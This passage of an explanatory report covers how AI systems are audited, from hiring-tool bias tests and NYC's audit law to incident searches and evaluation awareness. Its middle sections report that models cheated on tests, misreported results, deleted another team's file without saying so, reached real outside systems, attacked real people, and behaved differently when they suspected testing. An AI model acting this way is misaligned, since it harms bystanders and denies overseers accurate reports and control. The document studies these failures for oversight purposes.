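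Publishing or storing only totals protects people much better, but the totals have to be coarse. Suppose 120 people apply in a month, and the company divides them by three score bands, two formats, two sexes and four age groups. That makes 48 combinations, averaging 2.5 people each. If only one woman over 60 sent a photograph, the table shows her score band. Merging the age groups would protect her, but an auditor could then no longer see from the table whether the tool marked down older applicants.

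Vehicle law is a partial model. The European Commission's regulation forbids the data that investigators retrieve from a car's crash recorder to include the date, the time or anything else that identifies the car or its owner. The data instead include the time between events, which is enough to reconstruct their order. In the driving system's own record, each event must be traceable to the software version in use at the time.

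The tool company could similarly keep only the data each purpose requires. To calculate drift, it needs only the number of applicants in each band and the version that scored them, and it could keep those counts for years at little risk to anyone. To reconstruct one applicant's score, it needs her CV, which it could store with restricted access and delete once she could no longer bring a claim. An auditor couldn't use the counts to test a new suspicion later, such as bias against trade union members, because they don't record membership. Some audits will remain impossible if the company protects applicants' privacy properly.

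### When a baseline goes out of date

A baseline describes one version of a system in one environment, and both can change quickly. Workshop participants found it hard to keep up with suppliers that release new versions rapidly and add AI features to products already in use. People also adapt to a system. If applicants learn that the hiring tool rewards certain phrases, they will start to use them, and scores will rise even though neither the model nor the quality of the applicants has changed.

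The company can separate some of these causes by scoring a fixed set of CVs again every month. Suppose it saves 300 CVs, of which 60 score 70 or more in the first month. Later, the share of new applicants in that band rises from 20% to 30%. If about 60 of the saved CVs still reach 70, the applicants have probably changed, but if 90 do, the tool has changed. The company has to keep the saved set from the developers, or they may adjust the tool to it. The set will also gradually stop resembling the CVs that people send. Before an update, the company could also score the same new applicants with both versions for a few weeks, if the model company keeps the old one available.

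New tools are a bigger problem because they change what the system can do. Suppose the tool company lets the model search the web for each applicant. The score now depends partly on what the search finds that day, so two identical CVs can get different scores based on information in neither CV. The old distribution of scores is still a valid record of the system that read only CVs, but not of the current one.

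The company might then turn the tool into an agent that ranks applicants, emails the best ones, books interviews in the employer's calendar and updates the employer's personnel database. Score bands would cover only the ranking. An auditor would also want to know how often the agent contacts the wrong person or overwrites a record, but the evidence would be spread over systems that belong to different companies. Rao and colleagues cite research on large distributed systems in which communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. Auditors also have no standard way yet to identify which agent took an action.

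Replaying saved cases works less well for an agent that uses a calendar and sends emails than for a scoring tool, because the calendar has filled up since the cases were saved and a repeated email would reach a real applicant. The company could test the agent with a simulated calendar and mailbox, but this would only show how it behaves in the simulation. A baseline for real use would have to record which systems the agent could access and what it was allowed to do in them, and the company would need a new baseline whenever those permissions changed.

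## How can an auditor recognise misbehaviour?

A baseline can show that the hiring tool's scores have changed, but not whether the new scores are wrong. To recognise a wrong score, the auditor would ideally compare it with the correct answer, or ground truth. The ground truth is available immediately for some questions, only later for others, and never for many.

### When does the right answer arrive?

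| | At once | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Whether the tool copied a graduation date correctly from the CV | How well a new employee does in the first year | How well a rejected applicant would have done |
| Medicine | Whether software copied the prescribed dose into the patient's file | Whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, once a biopsy settles it | Whether a patient who had surgery would have recovered without it |
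| Chatbots | Whether a quotation appears in the document the chatbot cites | Whether code it wrote fails under heavy use months later | Whether a user who took its advice to leave a job would have been happier staying |

If the correct answer is immediately available, a program can count errors in thousands of cases with little effort. An auditor needs to check more than these errors, because a tool can copy every date correctly and still rank the applicants badly.

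When the correct answers become known late, they usually become known for only some cases. Suppose software reads 1,000 scans and flags 100 of them, and biopsies find cancer in 60. The auditor knows that 60% of the flags were right. But doctors have no reason to perform biopsies on the other 900 patients, so nobody knows how many cancers the software missed. If it missed 20, it found 75% of the 80 cancers, but the auditor might not learn this for years.

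The employer has the same problem with the applicants it rejects, but could reduce it with little extra work. Each month it could interview ten random applicants from below the cut-off, without telling the interviewers which ones they are, and hire any who do well. Their performance in the job would give the auditor some evidence about unfair rejections.

An auditor who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should relate. Nobody knows what score an applicant deserves, but she should get the same score under a different first name. The paired CV test relies on this idea, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. This method can only find inconsistency, so a tool that gave every applicant a score of 50 would pass.

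### What stands in for the right answer

Auditors mostly fall back on human raters, a second AI model or complaints.

Human raters can appear more reliable than they are. Suppose two recruiters review the same 200 of the tool's scores and each objects to 5% of them at random. They would agree on about 90% of the scores because both accept most of them. Raters may also agree because they share a prejudice, and if the tool has the same prejudice, their approval will count in its favour.

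A confident explanation can mislead a rater too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model explained its work so convincingly that the grader seemed faulty, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported some numbers in its own code. The hiring tool writes two sentences to explain each score, so an auditor should ask recruiters to judge the CV before they see the score or the explanation.

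An auditor can use a second model to read every case, which people can't do. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests of models' hacking skills. Cheating meant going beyond the task or breaking the rules of the test, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. A Chinese report on the study, 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model did 475 runs, and the share with a cheating attempt ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. The models did not always admit to breaking the rules when the researchers asked them.

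AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had found by hand. AISI treats the counts as lower bounds, which seems right because this check can't cover cheating that people overlooked. A model used to check another may also make the same mistakes. If both learned from similar text and favour fluent writing, the second will approve when the first marks down a good warehouse worker for clumsy English.

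Complaints come from real use, so they can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. But people complain only if they notice a failure and expect a complaint to help. Someone who got an interview because of an error has no reason to complain. The number of complaints also depends on how easy the complaint form is to find. Complaints are therefore much better for discovering new kinds of failure than for estimating how common a failure is.

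### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the auditor wants to know how often the tool's explanations mention a qualification that isn't in the CV. This is easy to check, and the auditor finds no such error in the explanations for 300 randomly chosen CVs.

The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)^300. The auditor can find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5%:

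(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If an audit finds no errors in 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%, which is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. A tool that invented a qualification for 1% of applicants would pass such an audit about one time in 20, and it would make 10,000 such errors in a million decisions.

| Independent tests with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
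|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor took 30 CVs and tested each in ten layouts, the ten results for one CV would probably be similar. In the worst case they would always be identical, so the auditor would effectively have 30 tests and a bound of 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every failure. If a checker notices only half of the invented qualifications, the bound doubles to about 2%. Finally, the bound applies only to CVs like those in the sample, so 300 clean results on typed CVs would be very little evidence about CVs photographed with a phone.

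### Looking for something rare

Some failures are much rarer than 1% but serious enough that an auditor wants to find every one. Suppose the tool company has turned its tool into an agent that can send email, and in one case out of 10,000 the agent sends an applicant's file to the wrong person. The company buys a detector that catches 99% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other cases.

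| | File sent to the wrong person | Normal cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarms | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find 99 misdirected files. A reviewer who has dismissed the last 80 alarms may well dismiss the next one too, so the company could find far fewer than 99.

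Overall accuracy is nearly useless for judging a detector of rare events. The seller could truthfully call this detector 99% accurate, but one that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.99% of cases. The auditor should ask separately for the share of real events the detector catches and its false alarm rate.

A second detector could check the alarms from the first. If it were equally accurate and its errors were independent, about 98 real alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a reviewer could check in two or three days. But the errors of two language models are unlikely to be fully independent, because an email that is hard for one to classify may also be hard for the other.

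Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' real systems during tests of hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found some that the first scan had missed, and these contained a fourth incident, from January.

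Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The first search left out transcripts it should have covered, and the wider search is fairly reassuring about that gap. It is weaker evidence about how many incidents the reviewing model misses, because a reviewer that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four known ones about 5% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, and the reviewer and the models under review were all versions of Claude. An auditor could better measure how many incidents the reviewer misses by planting a few hundred invented ones of different kinds among the transcripts.

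### Incident reports and databases

Auditors can also learn from failures at other organisations. If other employers have found that a hiring tool invents qualifications, the auditor knows what to test first. Several public collections list such failures, but their definitions of an incident differ.

The AI Incident Database, which relies largely on news reports, accepts alleged harms and near misses. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies only when there is actual harm or a breach of fundamental rights law. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that tests AI models, concentrates on agents that overstepped their task or deceived someone. If the hiring agent prepared 40 rejection letters for the wrong applicants and a recruiter stopped them before they were sent, the AI Incident Database could list the event as a near miss. The tool company would have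 nothing to report under the Act, and the catalogue's editors would have to decide whether the agent had overstepped its task or just made a mistake.

The catalogue's totals also depend on what its editors chose to include. It draws on three sources and includes 18 incidents from the organisation's own tests, but it leaves out some of the cheating attempts those tests found. The number of entries therefore does not show how often agents cheat.

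A collection based on news depends on what journalists discover and find interesting. A famous chatbot that insults a customer will probably make the news, while a tool that gives lower scores to women at a warehouse may not, because the women don't know it is happening. If the number of entries rises from 100 to 150 in a year, AI may be causing more harm, more people may be using it, or more journalists may be covering it. Dividing by the number of uses would help, but companies seldom publish that number.

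News reports also tend to omit facts that an auditor needs, such as the model version, the settings and the number of people affected. Suppose a database has 40 entries on hiring tools, of which 10 name model A, 5 name model B and 25 name no model. Model A appears twice as often as model B, but the true count could be anywhere from 10 to 35 for A and from 5 to 30 for B. The database therefore can't show which model failed more often, and comparing their failure rates would also require knowing how many employers use each.

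Companies have weak incentives to fill these gaps. A company that searches its logs thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result, including in its own risk ratings. After the incidents in its security tests became public, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty following the disclosures.

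Aviation has reduced this problem by protecting people who report. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar system for AI would need an operator that companies trust and that victims don't suspect of helping to hide complaints.

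### The Commission asks after the event

The European Commission has been questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents the companies disclosed themselves. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, the model repository. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents the same month.

The AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on that report. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had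 changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

The answer to the first question depends on how a company defines an incident and how hard it searches for them. Anthropic would have answered three in July and four in September. The Commission could check the definition by reading it, but to check the search it would need access to the logs or an auditor who had it. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

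The companies can answer the second question only if they know whose systems their models reached. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected, so it should be able to answer the question for the incidents it found.

By early December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

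### When a model suspects that it is being tested

The incidents happened during tests, and auditors rely on tests to predict what a model will do in ordinary use. Those predictions are less reliable if the model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on the institute's tests of models before release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Other published figures for Claude models are much lower but measure different things.

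| What the testers counted | Model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which it considered whether it was in an evaluation | Mythos 5.2, before release | 96% |
| Transcripts in which it privately considered that it might be in a test | Mythos Preview, an earlier model | About 29% |
| Transcripts in which it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice | Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

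The second figure appears in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The third comes from Anthropic's own automated audit, in which a judge model scored what other tools had found in the model's internal calculations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts that figure at 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months.

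A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is or acting on the thought. The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. An auditor would need to know how often it has the same suspicion with real users. If it suspected a test in 95% of ordinary tasks, the suspicion would barely help it tell the two apart, but if it did so in only 5%, it could in principle behave well mainly when tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), treats whether a model can tell tests from real use as a separate question from whether it misbehaves.

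The effect on behaviour also varies between models. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice began the prompt by stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same statement made little difference (57% and 53%). If a regulator allowed cheating in up to 10% of attempts, Fable 5.2 would pass only with that statement in the prompt. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

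*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, found a gap in the opposite direction. When working as agents, all six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly, so a model may fail a safety test because it misjudges what the test measures and tries to pass on that basis.

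An auditor therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every result. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and will become harder to detect as models improve. AISI finds that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, so an auditor shouldn't treat the absence of alarms as proof of good behaviour.

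An auditor should take bad behaviour seriously even if the model thought the situation was unreal. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A clean result deserves more caution, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test.

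Auditors can make tests harder to recognise, and AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments to help with this. An auditor can also run the same test with and without an obvious hint and report both results, or compare the test with a sample of real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The problem is smaller for the hiring tool as long as it only scores CVs, because a well-written test CV looks like any other and the model processes one at a time. An agent with a mailbox and a calendar has access to many more clues. For instance, every message in the mailbox might have arrived on the same day.

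### Counting misbehaviour defined in advance

An auditor can avoid some arguments about what counts as misbehaviour by defining it before the test. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its safety tests. One test gives AI agents ordinary tasks, and the tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

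In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a test that defines cheating as a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. Faisal lists three forms: tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

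The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. A company choosing a model for an agent has good reason to look at the results, because the rates vary so widely.

An average over scenarios can hide a problem that matters to a particular customer. An agent that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. If the tool company's agent mostly did work like that one scenario, the relevant figure would be 20%. The average also gives every scenario the same weight, however common it is in real work. It counts a run in which the agent deletes a colleague's file the same as a run with a harmless trick.

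Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them, but outsiders therefore can't check whether the scenarios are fair. Readers also can't tell from the cheating rate alone whether a model behaved well because the scenario looked like a test.

The count also leaves out misbehaviour other than cheating. An agent that honestly followed the tool company's instructions to mark down career gaps would score 0%, and so would one that misread every photograph but reported its work truthfully. For the hiring tool, the auditor would have to write a separate list of forbidden behaviours, such as inventing a qualification, scoring an unreadable file or contacting an applicant without approval. Some of these are easy to count, but to count unfair treatment, the auditor would first have to define it as something specific, such as giving the same applicant a different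 score under another name.

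## What happened where audits were required or promised?

In 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers and state officials have since checked how employers and the city responded. The EU requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms, and six American AI companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

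### What New York City's law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023. The employer in the hiring example would need an audit of the tool if it recruited in New York, but the law would require nothing of the tool company.

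The auditor calculates the impact ratio for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. The audit does not cover age or disability. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median score for all applicants.

The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. Measured at the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 120 of them are men, the selection rates are 24% for men and 16% for women, and the ratio is 0.67.

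Before using the tool, the employer must post the following on the jobs pages of its website:

- the date of the latest audit and a summary of the results
- where the data came from
- the number of applicants in each group, with the rates and impact ratios
- the number of people whose sex or race is unknown
- the date the employer began using the tool

The employer must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. An applicant may ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

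The law sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one invented example in the city's rules, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. An employer that published this result would have met its audit duty and could keep using the tool, although it might still face a discrimination claim.

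Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the theoretical maximum is about $547,500 a year.

### Who decides whether a tool falls under the law?

The employer decides whether the law applies to its use of a tool. Under the city's rules, it applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement.

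Suppose the warehouse employer's written procedure weights the score at 30%, and a phone call and a recruiter's reading of the CV at 35% each. The law then doesn't cover the tool. Another employer that weights the same score at 40% and the other two at 30% each must have the tool audited. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that an applicant could therefore encounter the same tool at two employers and be protected by an audit at only one.

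The weight an employer gives a tool on paper may also differ from the weight it has in practice. A recruiter with 500 CVs to read might look only at the top of the ranked list, which would bring the tool back under the law. Outsiders can't see this, because the employer doesn't have to publish its weights or explain why it thinks the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues note that the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's decision.

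### Why a missing report proves little

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for finding nothing. The right-hand column below shows how the city's rules apply to each.

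| Why the students may have found nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the law applies to the tool |
| It decided that the law doesn't apply to its tool | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but chose not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
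| It sends its notice by email or post | No, the rules allow this for the notice |
| It posted the report or notice somewhere hard to find | Possibly, because the place must be "clear and conspicuous" |

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They can measure how many employers visibly comply, but not how many break the law. The city could have reduced the problem by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses a tool the law covers, because failing to do so would then itself be a violation.

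Employers that expect a bad result may also prefer not to publish an audit, or even commission one. A published audit with a low impact ratio could help somebody bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the city's fines. No federal body has promised to protect employers that publish their results.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because some of that software doesn't score applicants and the law covers only jobs connected to the city.

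The search was slow partly because the city keeps no central collection of reports. Some employers and auditors also posted each new audit at the previous one's web address, which erased the old results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they left it out. An applicant rejected in 2023 might therefore be unable to find the audit that applied to her.

Gerchick and colleagues report that the 13 distinct audit reports in the earlier study contained 386 impact ratios, of which 96% were above 0.8. These results look reassuring, but employers choose whether to publish, so published audits may have better results than audits overall. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get good results and 40 get bad ones. If 18 employers with good results publish and only one with bad results does, 95% of published audits have good results, compared with 60% of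 all audits.

Missing data are another reason for doubt. Gerchick and colleagues found that when they allowed for applicants of unknown sex or race, tools could often violate the four-fifths rule. In an invented example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The calculation leaves out another 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall below 0.80.

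Those 22 would have fared much worse than the other Black applicants, so this outcome isn't especially likely. But readers can't rule it out, because the employer has to publish the number of people with missing data but not how many of them the tool selected.

Pooled data can also hide a problem at one employer. The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose the warehouse employer selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, while other employers select 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women. The pooled selection rates are 30% for men and 28.6% for women, a ratio of 0.95. The warehouse employer could publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.50.

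An employer with too little data of its own may use an audit based on test data, if it explains how the data were produced. Gerchick and colleagues also found problematic uses of this option. A tool might treat men and women alike on tidy test CVs but differently on CVs from real warehouse applicants.

Audit providers working under the law had trouble getting the data they needed, according to research by Groves and colleagues that Gerchick and colleagues summarise. They also worried that the law left so much room for interpretation that a dishonest firm could pick whichever data made a tool look good. This would be hard to detect from a published summary, since a reader sees only the data the auditor chose.

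### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and found it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential cases.

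Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. One company could account for several of the 17, so the figure doesn't mean that over half of the companies broke the law. It does show that the city's review was unreliable, because two auditors with the same evidence should reach similar conclusions, and these two reached very different ones.

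The department had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, according to DLA Piper. It also had an arrangement to get technical help from the city's technology office. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department acknowledged its limited technical expertise but did not consistently ask for that help when deciding whether the law covered a tool.

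The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative. The department took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed companies with published audits. Employers that used a hiring tool but published no audit could not be in the sample, so the review doesn't measure how many employers ignored the law entirely.

The department relied on complaints to find such employers, but received very few. State auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's general phone line, to complain about hiring tools. The city misrouted 75% of these calls, so they never reached the department. On one call, the city told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Most of the test calls did not appear in the city's records as complaints about automated hiring tools.

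Better phone routing would solve only part of the problem. An applicant can complain about a missing audit only if she knows that the employer used a tool and that the law applied to it. An employer that ignores the law probably didn't send her a notice either. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply.

The department nevertheless told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the department fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, staff training, consultation with the technology office and closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare or to set up a process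 for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the auditors had identified, though it might look at some.

Researchers and officials disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement, which the department rarely used. The text of the law partly supports both views. It lets the city go to court to correct a violation without waiting for a complaint, but it doesn't expressly give officials access to an employer's software or records. The department could still have searched company websites, as the students did.

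There is little public evidence of what the city has changed since. An August 2026 copy of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page has instructions and an online form for reporting a missing audit, summary or notice, but it doesn't show when the department added the instructions. The only educational events it lists took place in May 2023. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation was still writing about what could happen if the department implemented the recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, though a study won't reveal which employers lack an audit.

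### What later state laws did instead

Two other states have since regulated hiring tools without copying the audit requirement. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect since January 2026. Employers also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics, and must tell employees when they use AI. The state has postponed the detailed rules on how to do this.

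Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. However, a court may consider evidence of bias testing when it decides a discrimination claim. This could give the warehouse employer a better reason to commission a good audit than New York's law does, because testing might help its defence, but probably only if the test is thorough. The employer could also decide not to test at all.

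Unlike New York's audit law, Illinois law prohibits the discriminatory effect itself. An employee in Illinois still has to discover and prove that effect, and without published audits she may have no figures to start from.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors more to examine than New York's law does. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor examines their compliance with many duties, including how they assess and reduce the risks of their recommendation algorithms. Large accounting firms have done much of this work, and the first reports became public in late 2024.

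The act deals with several of the weaknesses in New York. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor may not have sold the company related services in the previous year, and the fee may not depend on the result. The audit opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company has a month to explain what it will do about them. If the auditor can't assess something, the report must explain why, so readers can tell which duties the company met and which the auditor couldn't check.

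The act is much weaker on criteria. For example, it requires platforms to handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" way and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks. The Commission's audit rules require the company to provide the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. Suppose one platform defines "timely" as three days and meets that target for 98% of reports, while another defines it as one day and meets that target for 85%. An auditor who accepted both definitions could give the slower platform the better opinion.

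The audits have not replaced public enforcement either. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social media platform X €120 million under the act after its own investigation.

### Six AI companies promise to hire auditors

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed a two-page agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for the most capable models. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

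The accord had no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Date | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
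| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

None of these dates is a deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all before its auditor had examined anything. The auditor may also start work a month before the company has minimum standards for its controls, and those standards are the obvious criteria for the audit. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that companies will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". That could be a different job from assessing controls, because the auditor would have to watch the model itself.

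The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and contains no penalty. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also describes self-policing as one of the accord's basic terms. The companies have reputations to protect, and a public date makes a broken promise easier to notice. But a company can keep its promise by hiring an auditor for a very narrow task.

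Audit firms have made a similar objection. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help a developer design its safety controls and then assess them. A customer might also read a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the auditor examined only part of it. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business relationships, use defined criteria and submit to outside quality reviews.

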